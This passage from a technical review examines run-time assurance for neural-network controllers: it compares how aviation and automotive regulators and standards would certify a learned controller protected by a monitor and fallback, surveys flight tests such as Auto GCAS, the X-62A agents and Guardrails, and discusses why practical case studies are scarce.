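C′ and V′ are meant to be simpler sets of properties than C and V. Replacing C with C′ reduces the evidence needed about the controller, but adds the need to show R. Some evidence about the controller is still needed, because C′ is not empty. In the architecture that Rowanhill and colleagues specify, every component except the data recorder is a safety-supporting element, including the network.

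They went through the criteria for autonomous control in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. Where the handbook's own methods of verification would work, they kept them. They found two criteria that would be impractical to meet for a complex network by those methods:

- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events. The safety filter helps only with hazards that its constraints prevent. A filter that keeps an aircraft inside a geofence provides no evidence about collisions with other aircraft.
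- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the system as its parts are integrated. Here Rowanhill and colleagues found no limitation, because keeping the aircraft within its safety constraints is itself a main function of the control system, and the theory of the filter explains how to verify it.

To use the filter for these two criteria, an applicant would have to collect 51 pieces of evidence, by their count. (The entries in their breakdown by type add up to 55.) The largest group consists of proofs, equations and mathematical analysis. To show that the barrier functions are correct, for instance, the applicant needs:

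- a specification of each safety constraint, with sign-off from the authority
- a comparison of the vehicle model with more detailed simulations
- a table of limits for wind and other disturbances
- a reviewed derivation of each barrier function
- tests of corner cases and abnormal conditions.

The applicant must also show that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once.

A safety filter therefore reduces the evidence required about the network but requires considerable evidence about the vehicle, the environment and the mathematics. Engineers at least know how to produce that second kind of evidence.

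Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse several important sections of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. Because the network determines control behaviour, those sections could contain further criteria that a filter cannot help meet. The study is also a proposal to the military authorities, not a decision by them. Rowanhill and colleagues suggest that such arguments might later go into an annex of the handbook or shape a new edition.

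### Europe: a monitor for the gaps

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, divides its guidance on machine learning into four blocks: an analysis of trustworthiness, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. AI assurance covers most of the evidence about the network. It includes explainability and "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network works on inputs that were not in its training data.

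Run-time assurance belongs in the fourth block. EASA expects that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The applicant first plans the work for the other three blocks, then judges whether a risk remains that needs an extra layer of protection. One protection EASA names is to monitor the network's output in real time, disable the AI system when necessary, and recover with a traditional backup.

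EASA lets a monitor and a conventional fallback compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. For example, they could cover the remaining risk when a developer has documented the training data and tested the network thoroughly, but can't explain some of the network's choices or prove a tight enough limit on its errors with new inputs. The developer must still complete the safety assessment, the security work and the ethics assessment. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor and fallback, and may require them to be independent of the network.

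EASA sets no numerical limit on the gaps and asks only that the mitigation be in proportion to the remaining risk. It says mitigation is more likely to be necessary when the network is involved in more critical functions or has more autonomy. An applicant with a highly critical network may therefore have to provide both the evidence about the network and a monitor. Supporters of run-time assurance hope instead that a better monitor will reduce the work on the network.

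EASA's stated purpose for the mitigation is to minimise the probability that the learned component produces unintended or unexplainable outputs. This is slightly odd, because a monitor affects only what happens after such an output, not how likely it is.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications in which no learned component is at assurance level A or B, and in which developers have trained the network offline on labelled examples. They add that EASA allows no reduction in level merely because the learned component is part of a larger system. On a strict reading, applicants can't use the DO-178C provision that lets a function drop to level C if a level A monitor watches it. On a milder reading, an applicant may still use the architecture to assign level C to the network, but must then meet all the level C requirements, so the network still needs evidence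 of its own.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can make its objectives mandatory for an individual project by writing them into special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design with novel features. EASA says certification projects are already using its concept papers this way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, several manufacturers and equipment suppliers had applied, and EASA expected to issue the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

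### What the newer European proposals change

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on "advanced automation", in which a human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Both additions matter for neural network controllers, which developers often train by reinforcement learning because it is easier to score how well a machine moves than to label the right command for every situation. Issue 2 did not fully address such controllers, so developers had no complete set of objectives to meet, with or without a monitor.

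*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online guide to the draft's opening chapters, describes three changes that could affect monitors. First, according to the guide, EASA now presents safety risk mitigation mainly as a way to manage advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. If so, a monitor would compensate less for missing evidence about the network than it did in Issue 2. Second, under "delegated oversight", an independent technical system replaces a watchful human. This resembles a monitor, but its purpose is to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Third, EASA might reduce the assurance level by one for an AI system that makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The reduction would depend on the system's benefits, not on whether it has a monitor.

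A separate EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07, would lead to formal rules. Published on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended at first for the aviation areas named in the Act. In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled change process. The framework again includes safety risk mitigation, alongside technical robustness, explainability and human oversight. A second proposal is to connect the new specifications with existing aviation rules.

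In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter than EASA. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions, and wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aircraft system. A safety layer around an opaque network would not meet this objection, because the network's decisions within the layer's limits would be just as hard to follow.

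In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presents both documents as proposals. It comes close to accepting the logic of run-time assurance in another area, the AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Independent checking can therefore replace evidence about the AI. However, an engineer can take a week to check a tool's output and discard it if it is wrong, while a monitor in flight has a fraction of a second and needs a fallback that can take over.

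### The joint American and European standard

EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing ED-324, the draft standard for machine learning due on 31 December 2026, which SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists three supporting documents due on 30 June 2027, which cover background information, use cases, and what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. None of the listed documents is specifically about monitors or other protection through system architecture.

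The standard could still affect run-time assurance indirectly. A network behind a level A monitor may need to meet level C, and the standard's first issue should give developers an accepted way to do that. A developer who used reinforcement learning would probably have to wait for the gap analysis, and perhaps for a later issue.

The table shows how regulators and standards would treat a hypothetical applicant who wants a neural network to move an airliner's control surfaces. In this example, the function is level A, the developers trained the network offline by reinforcement learning, and a level A safety layer surrounds it.

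| Source | Legal standing | Position of the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary standard | The network needs no conventional assurance, but the standard was written mainly for drones |
| FAA | Binding performance-based rules; research plans for run-time assurance | Must agree the evidence with the FAA for this project |
| EASA, Issue 2 | Non-binding guidance | Training method not fully covered; network excluded unless its own level is C or lower |
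| EASA, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Training method covered |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Initial limit on criticality; no learning in flight |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft voluntary standard | First issue covers levels C and D; reinforcement learning comes later |

### Cars and industrial plant

Standards outside aviation make it easier to place the whole safety burden on the monitor. ISO 26262, the voluntary standard for vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from A (lowest) to D (highest). Developers may split one requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which can meet it alone. A grade D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM (quality management), where the QM element needs only ordinary good development practice.

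The last split fits run-time assurance well. The safety layer takes the full grade D requirement, and the network is rated QM. Under ISO 26262, the developer then does not have to show that the network is safe, but must show, to grade D, that a fault in the network cannot disable the safety layer. A car company could not use this split if the monitor relied on the network's own perception, because the monitor and the network would not be independent.

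ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network can cause an accident even when it works as built, for instance by misjudging an unusual scene. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for vehicles that use AI. If an AI element carries a safety requirement, its developers need an assurance argument supported by evidence about the element's data, training and testing. A monitor therefore reduces this work only to the extent that it takes over the safety requirement from the network.

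For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts uses of AI by their role in safety. A network that makes decisions inside a safety function is in the most demanding category. A network outside the safety function that can affect it only indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act, is in a much less demanding one. The document is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements.

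## What has been built and tested?

Run-time assurance has protected aircraft in daily service since 2014, but the uncertified controller in that system is a human pilot. Since December 2022, learned controllers have flown full-size fighter aircraft on test flights with pilots aboard.

### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the unconscious student pilot out of a dive in May 2016. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares its path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The cockpit had already given spoken warnings, first "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", but the student could not respond. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun installing the system less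 than two years earlier.

The system took decades to develop. On an early experimental F-16, it made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, and in 1995 it saved that aircraft from a real crash. Flight tests of a later version began in 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If every recovery succeeded, and the tests were independent and typical of emergencies in service, those 1,600 recoveries would show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 0.2% of demands.

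The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots as of November 2024. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk, a defence news site, reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. By Lockheed Martin's count, it saved more people than forecast within about ten years, and nearly as many aircraft.

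These counts include only successes. To work out how often the safety layer fails, an engineer would also need the number of crashes it should have prevented but didn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. If that were its success rate in service, it would miss 2% of demands. A neural network with such a safety layer could make a dangerous error only once in 20 million hours:

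10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

An airliner should be easier to protect than a fighter flying low through mountains, so its safety layer might do much better. Still, a 2% miss rate is 20,000 times the one in a million required if the network errs once in 1,000 hours.

The false-takeover requirement is that a recovery must not start while the pilot still has more than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the 2016 dive the aircraft lost over 900 feet a second on average, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. The last research flight, over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, tested whether pilots could fly low without what the U.S. Air Force calls "nuisance fly-ups".

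This requirement doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, because the 1.5 seconds came from pilots' comfort limits. A network also won't switch the system off because of nuisance interventions, so a designer could let the monitor intervene earlier. How much earlier would depend on how much performance the operator was willing to lose. But a network might routinely fly closer to the ground than any pilot would, and trigger many more recoveries.

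Auto GCAS also differs from the proposal for neural networks because it was added to an aircraft that pilots had already flown for decades. Nobody had to accept the safety layer in place of evidence about the pilot. If the system fails without causing an unwanted manoeuvre, the F-16 is no less safe than it was before the system was installed. A network approved only because of its safety layer would have no earlier safety record.

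The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft (*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 2024). Engineers have also combined it with a system that prevents mid-air collisions. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force described the ground-collision system as still expanding and receiving upgrades (*Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

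### Learned agents on fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software. In December 2022 machine-learning agents took control of its flight path, which the school's commandant, James Valpiani, called a first for fighter aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023 under Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

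The agents had learned to dogfight in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the developers added one before the real flights. They also trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and stay inside the flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres the aircraft can safely fly). All this is evidence about the learned component itself, which a team that relied entirely on a safety layer would not have needed.

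The X-62A also has an automatic cut-off. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the aircraft's simulation system confines experiments to part of the F-16's full envelope. If an experiment crosses one of the limits, known as safety trips, the system turns off the experimental controller and the aircraft handles like an ordinary F-16 again. This fallback still needs a safety pilot to fly the aircraft, and the unused part of the envelope gives the pilot room to recover.

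The pilots aboard did not have to use the safety switch in the dogfights, DefenseScoop reports. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. Neither statement covers the automatic cut-off, which could have tripped without a pilot intervening. Assuming the flights were independent, 21 without a takeover are also too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that pilots would have to take over on 13% of flights.

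The software also changed over the course of those flights. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, and could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft or sometimes after take-off. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) says the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Supporters of run-time assurance want this freedom to replace the learned part quickly, but here it probably depended on having a trusted pilot aboard and a restricted flight envelope.

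The dogfights also show the limits of a human fallback. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds, and a pilot who needed two seconds to take over would have been too late to prevent a collision. The team reduced the risk by starting with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes.

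None of this led to certification. According to Breaking Defense, Valpiani said in April 2024 that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The safeguards made the flights acceptable as experiments on a test range, which is a much weaker approval than certification.

In April 2026 AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor pod to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme installed an agent from an outside developer and tested "enhanced safety rules", which prevent an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. These rules are closer to the architecture in ASTM's standard than a pilot monitoring the agent is, but Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*,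 does not say how often they intervened or whether they always worked. Test pilots still fly aboard so that they can disengage the agent, according to a report by The Aviationist (2026) on missile-evasion software.

DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet under a programme called VENOM. An added kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. The pilot monitors the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, so one person serves as both monitor and fallback, as on Kannan's experimental aircraft.

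Leaving the core software alone helps the safety argument. When the pilot takes over, the aircraft flies on software with a long service record, and engineers have to examine only the kit and its connections. They must still show that the switch works whatever the agent is doing, and that the kit can't send commands after the pilot turns it off.

### A safety filter on the X-62A

The X-62A has also flown with an automatic safety filter called Guardrails, this time with a human pilot as the uncertified controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026) tested it on five flights in September 2024 and believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. An earlier version stopped a small four-rotor drone flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence.

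The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state. It takes the smallest safety margin found along the simulated path, h, and uses it to mix two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_turn, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how quickly control shifts as the margin shrinks. When βh is 3, the fallback has a 5% share of the command. At 0.7 it has about half, and at zero it has full control.

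Guardrails largely answers Jäger and colleagues' objection to blended control, because the fallback has full control at the edge of the recoverable set. A blended command may move the aircraft towards that edge but, if the model is accurate, can't move it across. Blending also takes less computation than an ordinary implicit filter, because Guardrails needs only the value of h. This made the method practical for a model with eight state variables.

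The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The table gives the main tests that Singletary and colleagues describe.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Height of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed towards the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed within both limits, with some bouncing |
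| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew alongside it |
| Geofence, height floor and load together | Repeatedly tried to break the limits for 10 minutes | Geofence and floor held; load slightly exceeded its limit |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes despite the excess loads. In a strict safety case, each excess load would be a violation. They happened because Guardrails limited the *commanded* load and relied on a simple model in which the real load approaches the command smoothly and never overshoots. The aircraft's actual controls are more complicated. Adding a margin to the command limit would remove the problem.

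The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while Guardrails was protecting its height and position. The filter had no limit for this hazard, so it could occur even when every limit the filter enforced was satisfied. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

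The bouncing occurred when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit and control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the fallback. A steeper shift towards the fallback would have reduced the bouncing, but the designers decided against it because they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. They would have less reason to compromise if a neural network replaced the pilot.

These flights are useful evidence for filtering neural networks because the pilots behaved like a hostile controller, and the filter's proof doesn't depend on what sends the commands. But Guardrails was experimental and uncertified, and the flights did not rely on it alone for safety. The aircraft had its own safety trips, and a pilot overrode Guardrails to end one of the tests.

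### Neural networks on smaller machines

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to inspect a spacecraft, a task that comes before servicing or repair in orbit. Drones stood in for the inspecting craft. The networks ran behind an automatic safety layer that enforced several limits on the drones' position and velocity in real time.

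The demonstration combines all the main parts of the proposal: a learned controller, an automatic monitor and flying hardware. It tests whether the software works with real sensors, delays and disturbances. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in orbit, where a craft keeps drifting with its engines off because there is little air to slow it down.

Among ground systems, Jäger and colleagues' parcel robot and the packing robot supervised by RoboMonitor have also run on real hardware. Synergistic Simplex was tested in simulators.

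### Taxiing with a neural network

Keeping an aircraft on a runway is easier to monitor than a dogfight, because the safe area is fixed and an aircraft on the ground can stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing system from Collins Aerospace, built around a Boeing challenge problem in a DARPA programme. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a conventional controller uses this estimate to steer.

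Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system uses this estimate by preference.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centre line by detecting edges and patterns. It replaces the GPS monitor when GPS is missing or has the larger error, and can also correct the position that the GPS monitor has accumulated.
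- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it only when both of the others are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. The safety layer then checks the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now. If either is too far from the centre line, the aircraft slows down or stops.

Often the aircraft only needs to slow down. Suppose it is taxiing at 10 m/s, pointing 5 degrees away from the centre line, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it needs 6.25 m and drifts about 0.5 m. Slowing also leaves more time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall. The designers wanted to avoid unnecessary halts because an aircraft standing on a runway can block another.

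The engineers tested the safety layer with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One had learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The safety layer intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many times it intervened or whether the aircraft was real or simulated.

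The engineers used formal specifications to generate the selector and the software that orders a slowdown or halt, along with proofs of correctness. These proofs cover how the software reacts to the position estimates. The accuracy of those estimates depends on the sensors and needs separate evidence.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They seem able to for taxiing, but this raises the FAA's question of why the backup isn't the primary system, because the GPS monitor estimates exactly what the network does. Cofer's general answer is that the learned component provides accuracy, performance and efficiency. For taxiing, that justifies the extra complexity only if the network steers noticeably better than a GPS-based controller would.

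Another monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data. The system uses this check to decide when to resume after a temporary slowdown or halt. This is riskier than using it to intervene earlier, because a mistake returns control to the network too soon. The conventional monitors would then have to catch the error.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu (2022), tests a different monitor with a taxiing network in the X-Plane flight simulator. This monitor can apply rules about time as well as simple limits. For example, it raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts for more than ten seconds, which gives the controller time to correct the error first. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course would drift 8.7 m, or about 28 feet, in that time.

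He and his colleagues also looked for a sensible limit on the aircraft's distance from the centre line. They varied its starting position and heading, then recorded whether it stayed within each limit for the whole run. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. A monitor that triggered at 30 feet would therefore have intervened in nearly every run, while one that triggered at 50 feet would never have intervened.

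Runs that started left of the centre line tended to go better than those that started right of it. He and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the training data, the camera position or the controller. The difference is useful information about the network, but Fenn and colleagues warn that a network's test results are a poor basis for a safety limit. A limit of 50 feet is safe only if the runway is wide enough to give the fallback room to stop the aircraft.

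### A neural controller and a safety filter in simulation

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical X-62A or Learjet test, called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a leader. A safety filter would prevent a collision and keep the wingman inside a geofence. The test aircraft's safety trips and a human pilot would provide further protection.

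The test would take place only by day, in good visibility, with no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft at a safe distance. A minimum height would keep the aircraft clear of the ground. These restrictions remove hazards that the filter can't handle, so a successful test would be evidence only for those conditions.

An earlier project, Have Raider, flew a similar task with a conventional controller. Its automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, while a safety pilot provided the protection. Engineers could use the same method with a neural network to count false takeovers before letting the monitor take control.

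*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a neural network with a safety filter on a simulated X-62A. The network was trained with reinforcement learning to hold a given height, heading and speed, using the throttle, roll rate and load. In the test, it was flying towards another aircraft, and the filter had to change the network's commands to avoid a collision.

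The designers developed the filter with a simpler model of the aircraft, then tested it on a model built from flight-test data. The test checked whether the filter still works when the aircraft differs from the equations used in the proof. The Guardrails flights tested this more severely, because a real aircraft can also behave in ways that neither model includes.

The table compares the main systems for full-size aircraft.

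| System | What the uncertified part controlled | What the monitor checked | What the fallback did | Interventions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Human pilot flew the aircraft | Predicted path against terrain | Rolled level and pulled up | 12 saves by Lockheed Martin's count | In service; not a substitute for evidence about the pilot |
| Learned agents on the X-62A, 2022–2023 | Flight path, including dogfights | Pilot watched the agent; safety trips enforced a restricted envelope | Pilot flew the aircraft | No pilot takeovers needed in 21 flights; safety trips not counted | Experimental flights; no certification route in 2024 |
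| AI agent on a VENOM F-16, 2026 | Flight controls and sensors | Pilot watched the agent | Pilot flew the aircraft on its existing software | No count from DARPA | Experimental flights |
| Guardrails on the X-62A, 2024 | Human pilot commanded roll and load | Load, height and geofence limits | Blended in a level turn; limited the load command | Repeated, in deliberate tests | Experimental flights; safety did not rest on the filter alone |
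| Collins taxiing system, 2020 | Neural network estimated position for steering | Present position and predicted stopping point | Slowed or stopped the aircraft | Intervened with badly trained networks; no count from Cofer | Research demonstration; proofs for the decision software |

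## Why are practical case studies so scarce?

Only a few of the systems built so far pair a learned controller with an automatic monitor on real hardware, and none of those projects led to an authority approving the system for routine service. This scarcity could reflect which projects published their results. Systematic reviews, which search a whole literature by fixed rules, are a better guide to how rare such studies are.

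### What the reviews counted

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020. They screened 13,464 results for relevance and quality and kept 217 papers. Most of these dealt with a single technical problem, such as making a network robust to unusual inputs, and only 14 proposed a way to certify a whole system.

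The central claim for run-time assurance, that only the fault recovery system needs certifying, appears in one paper in that group. But Tambon and colleagues found "little to none practical case study" in the group. They did not count how many papers involved hardware, operation or an authority, but they recorded the datasets used. Only about a fifth of these came from fields such as aviation or driving, and the most common were standard image collections like handwritten digits.

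Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, come closer to counting practical case studies. They reduced 9,147 search results to 136 studies, 100 of them academic and 36 from "grey" sources such as white papers, preprints and product documentation. About 53% tested their ideas in laboratories, simulations or academic examples, and 24% had no evaluation. Eighteen (13%) had an industrial evaluation, a category that also includes surveys of practitioners, and another three reported real-world experience.

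Only five of the 136 studies monitored systems trained by reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, and one of the five was in the industrial category. However, Naveed and colleagues excluded work on adapting a system to mitigate faults, so they may have missed some fallback designs. They also did not count hardware trials or decisions by authorities.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) includes only sources with evidence from practitioners or real deployments. Its search found 6,860 studies, of which 60 met all the criteria, and following references and citations added 34 more. Practical accounts of monitoring therefore exist, but they need not involve actuators, a fallback controller or certification. For example, a study of a company that tracks the accuracy of its shopping recommendations could qualify.

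*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) selected 70 articles on uses of AI in aerospace from an initial 246 and rated only three of the applications as hazardous if they failed. Its search terms were broad phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace", so it could easily have missed specialised work on run-time assurance. It also reports that commercial aircraft contained no AI components in 2024, not even in their entertainment systems.

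### What a typical study looks like

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, are a good example of the simulation studies that dominate this literature. Their monitor checks high-level commands, such as which lane to take, before a simulated car carries them out. A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still ruin the mission. They injected three types of fault into the commands:

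- The car reaches a required checkpoint late or skips it.
- The car approaches or enters a restricted region.
- The car loses so much time that it can no longer finish within its budget.

The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would break a driving-safety limit or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri ran each of six set-ups 108 times.

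| Set-up | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks mission rules in the present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance algorithm (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
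| Predicts driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The three set-ups that check only driving safety had no information about checkpoints or budgets, so they could not have detected these faults. The monitor in the second row detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of missions completed compared with having no monitor, because it often intervened too late.

The 95% confidence intervals, about ±9 percentage points, match what 108 independent runs would give. But the runs shared three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The test for false takeovers may have used only six fault-free runs for each prediction length, since its mission success rates are all multiples of a sixth.

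The main experiment used a rule-based planner, not a neural network, to produce the commands. A pilot with 36 runs per set-up also tested a pretrained network. The network completed 28% of missions alone and 75% with the full monitor, the same share as the rule-based planner with that monitor in the same pilot. This is consistent with the claim that a safety layer can work with different controllers, but 36 runs per set-up are weak evidence.

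Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed runs. The fallback had already activated in all of them, and 24 involved a driving-safety failure. They conclude that the fallback's limited ability to recover was the main weakness. In a certification case, those 24 runs would count as evidence against the premise that the fallback can keep the car safe from any state in which it takes over.

The simulation also leaves out worn brakes, dirty sensors and other programs competing for the processor. Because the experimenters chose when the faults would occur, it can't be used to estimate how often a real planner would produce them.

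Other published work concentrates on how to build these systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), for instance, gives implementation details for two uses of deep learning. Those details help engineers, but an applicant for certification also needs to know what evidence an authority would accept.

### Weighing the explanations

A safety layer with a certified fallback may cost nearly as much as a certified conventional controller. Suppose a conventional autopilot costs 100 units to develop and certify, a simpler certified fallback costs 70, and the rest of the safety layer costs 25. The developer saves only 5 units and still has to pay for the network and any evidence about it. The project makes little commercial sense unless the network flies much better than the conventional autopilot.

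The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because it comes from engineering difficulties rather than published costs. Luettig and colleagues report that finding a simpler, easily verified backup is difficult for complex systems. Ferreira and colleagues find the same for machines that rely on cameras, where the usual recovery is to brake or return control to a person. The explanation does fit the published work, which includes taxiing aircraft and packing robots, since both can simply stop.

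With perception, engineers also often can't specify what the monitor should check. Ferreira and colleagues add that most studies of perception monitors examine how the monitor flags a problem but not how the system then recovers. Testing is laborious too, because the correct answer is often unavailable while the machine runs, so engineers have to record the camera frames and sensor values and label them afterwards.

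*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) found that some drone monitors scored well on their own measures but did little for the safety of the whole system. A researcher can therefore publish a promising detector without knowing whether it would prevent accidents. However, this problem can't explain the shortage of case studies for geofences or minimum heights, which are easy to specify.

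The lack of a settled route to approval affects those simpler cases too. Luettig and colleagues describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which standards record practices that have worked in flight, but an aircraft needs certification before it can fly and provide that experience. Applicants may propose their own method of showing compliance, but they can't be certain the authority will accept it, so a company could spend years on a safety layer and then have to certify a conventional controller anyway. This is a strong explanation for the missing approvals but a weaker one for the missing hardware trials, because a developer can test a robot indoors or fly an experimental aircraft without certifying it for routine service.

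Some safety cases may exist but remain private. About 40% of the papers reviewed by Tambon and colleagues came from companies or collaborations with them, but companies seem less willing to publish evaluations. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, about 60% of the grey-literature sources proposed a solution without evaluating it, and only one of the 36 reported an industrial evaluation. Nearly 70% mentioned no limitations, although a safety case has to explain in detail where a system stops being safe. Luettig and colleagues suggest that companies have a motive for secrecy because labelled data are expensive and sharing them can weaken a competitive advantage. This evidence does not show how many private safety cases exist.

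Industrial plants may also use this arrangement under another name. For example, a network could adjust the temperature of a chemical reactor while a conventional interlock cuts the heating at a fixed limit. The plant's engineers would have little reason to call this run-time assurance, and they might hardly mention the network in their safety documents. Tambon and colleagues would probably have missed such a plant because they limited their search to transport, using terms such as "automotive" and "avionic".

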